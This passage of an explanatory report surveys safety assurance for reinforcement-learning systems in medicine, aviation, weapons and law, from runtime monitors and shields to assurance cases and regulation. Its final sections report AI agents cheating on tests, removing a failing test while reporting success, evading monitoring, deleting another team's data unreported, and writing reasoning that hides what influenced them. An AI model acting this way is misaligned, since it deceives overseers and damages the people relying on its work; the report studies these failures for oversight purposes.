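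The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a drone is descending at 100 metres per second and its backup needs 400 metres to level out. To keep the drone above 3,000 metres, the monitor must switch to the backup at 3,400. If the altitude reading is a second old, the monitor must switch when the reading is 3,500. The drone then stays above 3,000 metres whatever the learned policy does, provided that the altimeter is accurate, the switch works, and the backup can recover from every situation in which it might take over.

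Engineers usually prove that last condition in advance, which limits them to simple backups. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof. In its case study, a system using neural networks provably avoided collisions between F-16s, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

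An aircraft that avoids every collision may still run out of fuel before it reaches its target. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters focus on dangers such as collisions and do not check whether the vehicle can still complete its mission.

Hospitals face a harder problem, because no treatment reliably returns a patient with septic shock to safety. Even under the best policy in Gross's analysis, 12.5% of patients die. A hospital could use its standard treatment protocol as the backup, but it could then guarantee only that the patient would receive ordinary care.

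### Limits built into the training

Designers can also try to make the policy itself respect a limit. They define a cost $C(\pi)$, such as the average number of guideline violations per patient, and a limit $d$. The training then maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty that rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. This needs no model of the patient and no extra component at the bedside. But Goodall and Belardinelli point out that it enforces safety only on average, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add that it cannot provably guarantee safety at any particular time. A limit of one violation per patient would permit a policy that treats nine patients perfectly and violates the guidelines ten times with the tenth.

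Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared penalties with enforcement on ICU-Sepsis, using four rules derived from treatment guidelines. Their penalised policy had a violation rate of 22.88%, the lowest of any trained policy. Adding a filter that checked each dose before use reduced the rate to 0.41%. The filter changed about 21% of the policy's decisions, so it determined a large part of the treatment. The penalised policy's survival rate was 78.4%, about the same as Choudhary and colleagues found for random dosing.

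The four methods make quite different demands on the model and the sensors:

| Method | What it can guarantee | What the model must get right | What the sensors must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Exact probabilities for one policy, or bounds for all policies | Every relevant transition probability | The state that the policy sees |
| Shield | A limit on total risk, if its design budgets for it | The safety-relevant probabilities, or ranges that contain them | The state that the shield sees |
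| Runtime assurance | The system stays within set limits | How the system moves before and after the backup takes over | The distance to each limit, in time to act |
| Constraint-based training | At best, an average cost below the limit | Nothing in advance, but use must resemble training | The same inputs as in training |

None of these methods can correct faulty sensor readings. If the blood pressure sensor sticks, a shield that relies on the same chart data as the policy will allow the same needless increases in vasopressor. A second, independent sensor would help, as would a cap on the total dose over 24 hours, which the shield could enforce without blood pressure data.

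### Explaining what the shield blocked

A shield can be as hard to read as the policy it restricts, because it is usually a table of permitted actions with thousands of entries. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) turn this table into small decision trees that an operator can use to answer questions in stages. Their method first sorts states into four groups: safe (every action is acceptable), critical (only some actions are), dangerous (no action is, but no violation has happened yet) and unsafe (the violation has already happened).

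In their example, a car is at position 3 with an obstacle at position 7, and the operator asks why the car is not allowed to keep its speed. The first tree shows that the state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The second shows that only braking is allowed because the distance is under 5 metres. If the operator asks for more, a third tree shows that the car would reach position 5 at its current speed, and would then collide within two steps even if it braked.

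For a simulated three-lane highway, the shield's table had 232,216 entries, while the first tree had 57 nodes and the second an average of 45. For an aircraft steering along a taxiway, one version of the table had 1,105 entries, while the first tree had 21 nodes and the second had 6. The first tree classifies every state as the shield does, so the usual doubt about whether a post-hoc explanation is faithful doesn't apply to it.

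These trees explain why the shield forbids an action, but not why the policy chose one. An operator could learn that braking and changing lanes are both allowed without learning why the car keeps changing lanes. Knowing why an action was blocked may be enough for someone deciding whether to override the block, but Rieder and colleagues measured only the size of the trees and left a study with real users to future work. The trees also stay small partly because designers can supply helpful measurements, such as the distance to the nearest hazard, whereas a patient's chart has no single number for the distance from harm.

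### Deploy, do not deploy or abstain

A shield supervises a policy after somebody has decided to use it. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a statistical test for the decision itself, which works as follows:

1. The operator writes a "contract" that sets out the expected operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure rate (5% in the experiments) and a conventional controller to fall back on.
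2. Software simulates the policy under problems such as sensor noise and delays, and concentrates on conditions near the boundary between success and failure.
3. A small neural network predicts the policy's failure rate from the results.
4. The software works out a safety margin by checking the network's predictions on 500 other policies, whose failure rates it has measured separately.
5. If the prediction plus the margin is at most 5%, the answer is to deploy. If the prediction alone is above 5%, the answer is not to deploy. In between, the method abstains and the conventional controller runs the plant.

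With a margin of one percentage point, for example, the method would approve a policy with a predicted failure rate of 3%, abstain at 4.5% and reject at 8%. Abstaining is useful because it signals that the evidence is too weak without exposing anyone to the policy.

Jang and colleagues prove that the chance of a policy being both unsafe and approved is at most 10%. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the 10% is a share of all candidate policies, not just the approved ones. If the method approved 20 policies out of 100, 10 of them could be unsafe and the bound would still hold. If fewer than 10% of a developer's policies were unsafe, the method could approve every policy and still meet the bound.

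The experimental results were better than the guarantee requires. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The method gave a definite answer for 88.6% of candidates. But when actual conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%.

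The proof also assumes that a candidate is statistically like the 500 policies behind the safety margin. A developer who submits the best of many versions, as GLUCOSE's did, breaks that assumption. A 5% failure rate may be acceptable for a paper mill with a reliable fallback, but it is far above aviation's target of one in a billion. Jang and colleagues say their method should not replace certification in aviation or medicine.

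### Which limits can be written as formulas?

The taxiing aircraft in Rieder's experiments must keep its heading within 20 degrees of the centreline and its position within 0.8 metres of it. In the logic that these tools use, that is one line:

$$\Box\,\big(|\text{heading error}| \le 20^{\circ} \;\wedge\; |\text{distance from centreline}| \le 0.8\text{ m}\big)$$

The box symbol means "always". Sensors measure both quantities, engineers know how steering affects them, and nobody disputes that leaving the taxiway is bad. Altitude floors, separation between aircraft and no-fire zones on a map are similar. But a commander must also judge whether an attack's expected harm to civilians is excessive, and no sensor measures that.

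Insulin dosing is the medical example closest to aviation, because a rule such as "give no insulin when glucose is below 70" uses a number that staff measure often. Even that rule needs a limit on earlier doses, because insulin accumulates. For sepsis, a designer could easily write a formula that requires blood pressure to stay above 65. But Komorowski's team warned that treatments that improve the readings can worsen survival, so a shield that enforced the formula perfectly might kill patients. Gross shows that a formula can also include survival, but a patient's good also depends on pain, disability and whether the patient wanted the treatment.

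A fair criminal sentence is even harder to specify. One formula can keep a sentence below the legal maximum, and another can require equal average sentences for two groups. Neither formula can establish that two defendants deserve the same sentence, because the court has to decide which facts make their cases alike.

Some legal duties concern procedure, though, and a shield can enforce these well. A tax agency could require every return to have at least a one in 1,000 chance of audit, so that its estimates cover the whole population. The shield could enforce that minimum on any selection policy, including one that nobody can interpret. It would not need a model of how taxpayers behave, because the agency sets the probabilities.

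## What evidence would justify approval?

A proof or a successful test usually covers one risk, but an authority has to judge whether all the evidence together is enough. Engineers can present that evidence in an *assurance case*, often called a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that the risk from wrong vasopressor doses is under control. The engineers divide this into smaller claims until each rests on something an inspector can examine, such as a test result or a training log. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) reports that Britain requires such cases for defence, nuclear power and railways, and that its health service requires them for hospital software.

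### Six stages for a delivery vehicle

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, guides engineers in building such a case for a learned component. It assumes supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to RL and called the result AMLAS-RL. They demonstrated its six stages on a simulated delivery vehicle:

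1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the system and its surroundings, then set safety requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out, after 250 time steps, with a probability of at least 0.6. It must spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones, which could damage its cargo, and hit the obstacle on at most 10% of missions. The collision limit also protects the workers who would have to recover a damaged vehicle.
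2. **Requirements for the learned part.** In supervised learning, engineers have to translate a limit on collisions into something like a limit on how many objects a camera system may miss. The RL policy controls the whole vehicle, so its requirements are the same as the vehicle's. Engineers mark the ones that conflict with reaching the goal quickly, to warn whoever designs the reward.
3. **Data.** This stage changes most, because an RL agent generates its own data and there is no fixed dataset to inspect. Engineers instead write a training plan, a plan for the developers' own tests, and a verification plan for an independent team. The developers may not see the verification plan.
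4. **Learning.** The developers design the reward, train the policy and record their choices.
5. **Verification.** The independent team looks for failures, including ones that a high reward would hide.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the policy inside the complete system and log its errors. The log has to cover whole sequences of states.

The vehicle's results were as follows:

| Test | Reached the goal | Average time steps in zones | Hit the obstacle |
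|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | at least 60% | at most 20 | at most 10% |
| Developers, 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Independent team, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Independent team, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking, based on 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The vehicle seemed to pass until the independent team started it 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. It then failed to meet two of its three requirements. It never reached stage 6, and Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3.

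The passing results are also weaker evidence than they seem. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% has a 95% confidence interval from about 56.5% to 65.1%, so the true rate could be below the required 60%. Likewise, the true rate near the obstacle could meet the requirement even though the measured rate was 57.6%. The limit on time in hazardous zones applies to every mission, but the test results include only an average. A vehicle that spent 5 time steps in the zones on half its missions and 26 on the rest would average 15.5 but exceed the limit on half of them. A careful regulator could find both problems because the case lists each requirement next to its evidence.

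### Sudden changes in a sepsis dose

Jia and colleagues had already written part of a safety case for a sepsis policy. An intensive care consultant, two safety engineers and two machine learning engineers went through the treatment and asked what would happen if staff left out each step, did it late or did it incorrectly. They found six hazards for vasopressors alone. They did not count giving these drugs too early as a hazard, because doctors still disagree about whether early treatment helps.

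The team then looked at sudden changes in dose. Norepinephrine loses half its effect within minutes or less, so a sharp drop can make blood pressure collapse and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. They counted patients whose dose changed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute from one step to the next. Doctors had made such a change in 3% of 2,160 patients, while an RL policy based on an earlier published design would have made one in 35%.

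An evaluation of expected survival would not have shown this. The team added the latest change in dose to the policy's inputs and penalised large jumps during training, which reduced the figure to 8%. That improvement is probably the best argument for doing safety analysis while the policy is still under development. But the requirement was that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice", and Jia and colleagues judged that 8% met it, although 8% is nearly three times the doctors' rate. A numerical limit set before training would have made that judgement harder to defend.

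The team's case includes six barriers against the hazard that the policy might suddenly change a vasopressor dose. These are interpretability, the clinicians and their training, the evaluation, the design of the policy, the choice of patient data, and the alarms on the infusion pump. As evidence of interpretability, the team trained simpler models to imitate the doctors and the policy, and ranked the inputs that mattered most. An organ-failure score came first for both. But the simpler models predicted only whether a patient would get any vasopressor, not how much, so they don't show why the policy might suddenly change a dose.

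Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined the AI Clinician in a similar way in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They defined four kinds of unsafe decision, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, and retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision. Doctors had made such decisions at 2.2% of the recorded time points, and the retrained policy would have made them at 1.9%.

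That gain is small, and it depends on definitions that may be too broad. When mean blood pressure was below 55, doctors made the "unsafe" choice 54% of the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and acknowledge that the data probably include some dying patients whose treatment was deliberately limited. A filter could have blocked all four kinds of decision, but it would also have ruled out exceptions that doctors had good reasons to make.

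### Medical software in the United States

The dosing program would not qualify for the American exemption from medical device rules, because its advice is urgent. The FDA has not defined which decisions are "time-critical", according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), but the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives examples. Software that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours is a device, while the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against a version that predicts longer-term risk. The dosing program recommends a dose for the next four hours, so its advice is clearly urgent.

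The program might not qualify for the exemption for two other reasons. First, the FDA does not accept a specific treatment instruction as mere support for a doctor's judgement. It is lenient when only one option is medically appropriate, but in sepsis there are usually several. Second, the exemption excludes software that analyses a continuous stream of measurements, such as a bedside monitor's output, though it allows occasional blood pressure readings.

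A developer who accepts device regulation must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. For an opaque network, the developer can do this with tests and clinical data. The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices was still a January 2025 draft when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made finishing it a priority for the coming 12 months.

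A further difficulty is that the developer of a learned policy will want to retrain it after approval. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the developer seek advance approval for future changes by submitting a plan that describes the changes, explains how the developer will develop and test them, and assesses their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. The updates may be automatic or manual, and may go to every hospital or only some, but they must stay within the device's intended use, according to *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* by the law firm Ballard Spahr. For example, a plan might cover yearly retraining of a policy that advises doctors, but not a change that lets the policy control the pump.

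Such a plan is easier to write for a diagnostic model than for RL. A developer can check each new version of a tumour detector on the same set of scans with known answers, but no equivalent set exists for doses. A plan that relied on off-policy evaluation to approve updates would be using a method that once ranked withholding both sepsis drugs above ordinary care. A credible plan for a dosing policy would probably limit how far each update could change the doses, and require a period of supervised use for any update that exceeded that limit.

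These rules are a poor fit for hospitals that build their own models. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Much of the research on RL for sepsis comes from these centres.

### Medical software in Europe

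The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs treatment decisions goes into the highest class, III, if an error could cause death or irreversible damage, and vasopressor dosing surely qualifies. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, then reviews the design and the clinical evidence. Developers of class III devices normally have to test them on patients. The regulation does not require the software's policy to be one that people can read.

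The EU's AI Act has a provision similar to the American plans. A change to a system that keeps learning does not count as a substantial modification, and needs no new assessment under the Act, if the developer specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it. The Act's transparency duties will apply to medical devices from August 2028.

### Aircraft and weapons

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published some of the most detailed guidance on machine learning of any safety regulator, but the second edition, from March 2024, defers RL to a later edition. It covers only supervised and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in data without known answers), and only models that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025 the agency began to turn this guidance into formal rules.

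The training method matters for approval even if a finished RL policy looks like any other fixed neural network. One reason is that much of EASA's guidance concerns whether the training data are accurate, complete and representative. For an RL agent, that depends on the simulator, the reward and how the agent explored. Stage 3 of AMLAS-RL is an attempt to fill this gap.

EASA asks for enough information for engineers and investigators to analyse the system's behaviour, and for explanations that pilots can use during a flight. But it accepts that the system's inner workings may not be understood well enough, and allows extra safeguards, such as monitoring with a backup, to compensate for some of what remains unknown.

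The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons does not exclude any training method. It requires realistic tests, including tests against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended; otherwise, it must stop the attack or seek an operator's input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Developers must test the weapon again after later changes to show that the changes have not weakened its safety features.

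The requirement about adaptive opponents is especially important for RL. KataGo's developers could have tested it against strong human players for years without finding the ring trick, which came from a program trained only to beat KataGo. A serious test of a learned air combat policy would therefore include an opponent trained the same way, with plenty of computing power and access to the policy's network. The directive leaves such details to the testers, and outsiders seldom see their results.

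The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. It does not specify how detailed the explanation must be.

| Route | Where it asks for interpretability | What other evidence it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption from device rules | Clinicians must be able to review the basis of the advice | None in its place |
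| US medical device approval | No requirement for a readable policy | Tests, clinical data and a plan for changes |
| EU medical device approval | Output that users can interpret, from August 2028 | Clinical evidence |
| EASA guidance (RL not yet included) | Explanations for engineers and for pilots | Safeguards that partly make up for an opaque network |
| US weapons directive | Understandable controls, and technology that relevant staff can explain | Realistic tests and senior review |

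Formal proofs and shields could support an application under any of the last four routes, as long as the applicant can also justify the model those methods rely on.

### From old records to the ward

None of these authorities has set out a complete path to approval for an RL treatment policy. The medical literature suggests a series of stages, each exposing patients to slightly more risk and starting only after the previous stage has provided some reason to proceed.

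The first source of evidence is records of past care. They can be used to rule out policies they cannot support, and a hazard analysis like Jia's can use them to find dangerous patterns such as large jumps in dose.

*Simulation* lets developers create faults on purpose. They can freeze the blood pressure reading at 58, delay the laboratory results or double a patient's sensitivity to the drug, and watch what the policy does over three days. This is much more useful for insulin, which has a respected simulator, than for sepsis.

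In *silent running*, the program reads live charts and calculates doses that no doctor sees. Patients face almost no risk, and the developers learn whether the program works with live data. For example, a program trained on four-hour averages may have learned from readings taken after the dose was given, and its advice may be noticeably different without them. Silent running also shows how often the program proposes a dose that senior doctors consider dangerous. It cannot show whether patients would do better on the program's doses, because their doctors are still choosing the treatment.

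In the workflow that Jia and colleagues propose for *supervised use*, the doctor first writes down a dose, then sees the program's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. Researchers can compare the doctor's first and final doses to measure how far the advice changes doctors' minds, and check whether doctors are accepting bad advice. Once there is some confidence in the program, the hospital could stop asking doctors to write down a dose first.

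A *randomised trial* then compares patients whose doctors have the policy's advice with patients whose doctors do not. It would need about 2,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 17%. It would need more if whole hospitals took turns using the policy, as in the vasopressin timing trial, but that design stops doctors from carrying habits from one group to the other. Jia and colleagues report that some researchers consider randomised trials impractical for such tools because running two workflows side by side may confuse staff. These researchers prefer to compare results before and after the tool is introduced.

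A before-and-after study may be enough for a low-risk tool, but it seems too weak for vasopressors, because sepsis care changes from year to year for many other reasons. The developers should also stop retraining the policy during the trial, or at least set the rules for updates in advance, so everyone knows what the trial tested.

### Watching a system that keeps learning

The last stage, *monitoring*, lasts as long as the hospital uses the policy. The Oralytics trial shows what this involves when a system learns during use. Anna Trella and colleagues built an RL algorithm that decided, before each of a participant's two daily brushing times, whether to send a message encouraging them to brush. It updated its policy regularly with data from all the participants.

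The team could not pause the trial for a week to repair a fault, so it decided beforehand what the system should do when something broke. If an update failed, the algorithm would keep its previous policy, and if a phone did not receive the newest message schedule, it would use an older one. Automatic checks alerted staff to problems and sorted them by severity, with those that directly affected participants classed as most urgent.

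The team also kept the probability of sending a message away from both 0 and 1, so the algorithm continued to try both sending and not sending, and the researchers could later estimate whether the messages worked. A hospital policy that retrained on its own results without this protection would gradually stop producing the data that could reveal its mistakes. A tax agency has the same problem when it audits only the returns it already suspects, because it does not find the errors in the others.

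Most of this would be useful for a dosing policy, but a fault would be much more serious, because an old vasopressor dose could kill a patient, while an old message schedule is harmless. The backup in a hospital would have to be a doctor who knows the patient, and the hospital would have to keep enough doctors in practice.

Changes in outcomes also take a long time to detect. Jia and colleagues suggest testing whether deaths from sepsis change after the system is introduced. If a faulty update raised the death rate from 20% to 25%, a hospital would need about 530 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a conventional test, and by then about 26 more people would have died than expected. Staff therefore also have to watch for earlier signs: large jumps in dose, missing readings, charts unlike those in the training data, and a change in how often doctors reject the advice. A fall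 in rejections may be as worrying as a rise, because it could mean the doctors have stopped checking the advice.

### The case against assurance cases

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

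Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that this mistake is built into the method. People whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends that they look for ways the system could be dangerous instead. She also points out that there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

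The two York examples partly answer the first objection. Jia and colleagues started from hazards and found a serious one, and in the vehicle example an independent team with a secret plan found a weakness the developers had missed. Yet the sepsis team also judged 8% to be close to 3%, the kind of generous reading Leveson warns about.

A case can also look more rigorous than it is. The reward formula that Imrie and colleagues print subtracts a negative penalty for a collision, so the vehicle gains 10 points when it crashes. Their formulas for the model checker use the number 2 for a collision, then require outcome 2 in at least 60% of missions. These are almost certainly misprints, since the trained vehicle seldom crashed, but a busy inspector could easily approve the formulas without noticing such errors.

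Defenders of safety cases reply that a bad one shows the need for better ones. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent case would have found the Nimrod's fire risk, and recommended shorter and clearer documents. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study assurance methods, want whoever writes a case to list specific doubts about it and answer each one. For the sepsis policy, these would include the size of the remaining dose jumps and the imitation models that ignored the dose. An outside reviewer could add to the list, and the authority could refuse approval until the developers had dealt with the doubts on it.

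The usual alternative is a detailed standard such as DO-178C, which specifies the activities that developers must complete. This leaves less room for wishful argument, but it works only when engineers already know which activities make a system safe. Nobody knows this yet for RL, so a developer could complete every item on the list and still miss a serious fault.

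## Do the same demands fit language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Developers now use RL for an important part of the training of large language models, which choose words rather than the doses, manoeuvres or tax returns chosen by the policies described so far. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts, government agencies and law firms are beginning to adopt such models for research, drafting and document review. RL is therefore also entering these sectors through products that few buyers think of as RL systems.

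A language model can also generate reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences. These seem to be what doctors, judges and commanders have been asking for, provided they are the reasons that produced the answer.

### How rewards shape a language model

A language model starts as a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. In RL terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network. The reward usually comes once, after the answer is complete.

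The reward can come from human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second network scores highly. The reward can also come from a check, such as comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running a program against a set of tests.

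*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning abilities of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm compares that reward with the group's mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Those tokens include the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, RL makes any text that tends to come before a right answer more likely, whether or not that text describes how the network produced the answer.

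### A test from each sector

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results, published in *Science*, for MAI-DxO, a system that runs several language-model agents as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases, it reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians managed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

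The physicians were generalists working alone, and hospitals normally send cases this hard to specialists or teams. The simulation also did not measure whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital to compare the system's assessments with those of physicians.

RL played an indirect part in MAI-DxO. Choosing which test to order next, given its cost, is a sequential problem much like dosing, but MAI-DxO coordinates existing models and did not learn the task from reward. It did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whose general training includes RL. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models. We can't tell from the comparison how much of those models' strength came from RL.

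RL's contribution can be measured in the legal example, LegalOne, a family of small models for Chinese law. After training on legal texts and worked examples, the models went through five stages of RL: reciting statutes, finding the statutes that apply to a set of facts, answering multiple-choice questions with 16 options, predicting judgments, and drafting legal documents. On questions from China's legal qualification exam, RL raised the largest model's score from 56.4 to 62.4, but the smallest model's by only 1.5 points.

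In the fourth stage, a predicted prison term earns a reward of 1 if it is within 10% of the court's sentence and 0 otherwise. If the court imposed 36 months, a prediction of 33 or 39 months earns the full reward, while 40 months and ten years both earn nothing. The 10% margin is a sensible allowance for judicial discretion, but the model still learns to match what courts did. If courts punished one group too harshly, the model would be rewarded for predicting overly harsh sentences for that group.

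A cruder legal reward produced a worse result. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to reward the visible features of legal writing, such as citations, Latin terms and formal structure. The reward climbed steadily while accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50%, about what guessing would score on a balanced set, to 7%. The model had learned to write at length without committing to an answer. *Closing the Loop* proposes a reward that is harder to earn through style. The model translates legal rules into a formal language and earns reward when its translation passes a verifier and tests drawn from legal commentary.

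The national security example is a government test rather than a military deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cyber tasks and looked for cheating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. A test of finished models can't show which stage of training caused this, but cheating is a natural result of rewarding a model for passing a check. This matters for network defence because a model's report that it has fixed a weakness may mean only that the test for that weakness now passes.

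### Does the written reasoning count as an explanation?

Separate software usually explains a dosing network's decision after it is made, whereas a language model writes its own explanation before it answers. If the answer depends on that text, a reader can see at least part of the real process. But if the model would have given the same answer without the text, the explanation is post hoc even though it was written first.

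Researchers test this by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models with published weights, first alone and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint, and found that it did so in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to size. It also depended on the kind of hint:

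| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The professor's hint is the most worrying one for a hospital. A senior doctor's early guess in the notes could change the model's diagnosis, and nearly half the time the model's reasoning might attribute that diagnosis to the evidence instead.

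The exact figures depend on the method. A second way of judging the same cases put the overall rate at 82.6% and moved one model from 68.3% to 98.9%. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found much lower rates with a similar design: 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the gap partly to more explicit hints. Chen's group also found that when RL led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. This result is the most directly relevant to RL, because the reward encouraged the behaviour and gave the models no reason to disclose it.

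The models in all these experiments may be able to answer the questions without writing anything down. Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, according to work that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into written reasoning to see whether they change what follows, and concludes that the difficulty of the task affects how much the text matters. The reasoning written for a long calculation might therefore be more faithful than the reasoning written for a quick opinion about a defendant. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

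Training can also make a model's reasoning look more orderly than the process behind it. Li's team generated LegalOne's example reasoning with a system that could look up statutes and follow expert protocols. Another model then removed the references to those sources, rewrote the reasoning to read as a model's own analysis, and merged separate steps into one coherent argument. The team did this because users won't supply the same sources. But when a lawyer reads a tidy argument from LegalOne, that style comes from edited examples, and the exam scores don't show whether the argument produced the answer.

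The written reasoning is still useful. A lawyer can check whether a cited statute exists and supports the conclusion, just as an appeal court can review a judge's written reasons without knowing what went on in the judge's mind. Good written reasoning can justify a decision even if it doesn't explain what caused it. That may be enough for a draft that a lawyer will check line by line, but it would not satisfy the EU's Court of Justice, which asked for the principles "actually applied" to a person's data.

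### Reasoning and final reply

The user often sees only the final reply. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final reply in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information. That may be too strong, because the prompt asked for a choice among four options, and a short reply would leave out most of the reasoning.

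The same gap also occurs in real work, where it is harder to excuse. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which language models worked as programming agents. In one, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user in its summary, with a green tick, that the tests had been converted. Severe misrepresentation of success and severe evasion of monitoring each occurred in about 2% of sessions.

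In that case, the truth appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply. This supports Baker and colleagues' argument, which Young discusses, that written reasoning can help a monitor catch bad behaviour even if it describes the network's computation imperfectly. A hospital could have staff or software scan the reasoning for warning signs, but it should not treat their absence as evidence that all is well.

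### How often agents cheat

A language model that cheats on a task is like the car that stopped on the ramp, because it raises its score without doing the job. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

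Cheating rates in December 2026 ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so one developer's models can differ from each other almost as much as from a rival's. The low rates show that training with rewards does not inevitably lead to heavy cheating. But each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. A hospital whose work resembled that one scenario could see far more cheating than that. Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so they may cheat more in use than in tests.

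*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that a model's behaviour on a low-stakes test can indicate how it would behave in a hospital or a court. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives this view some support. Its experiments involved 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

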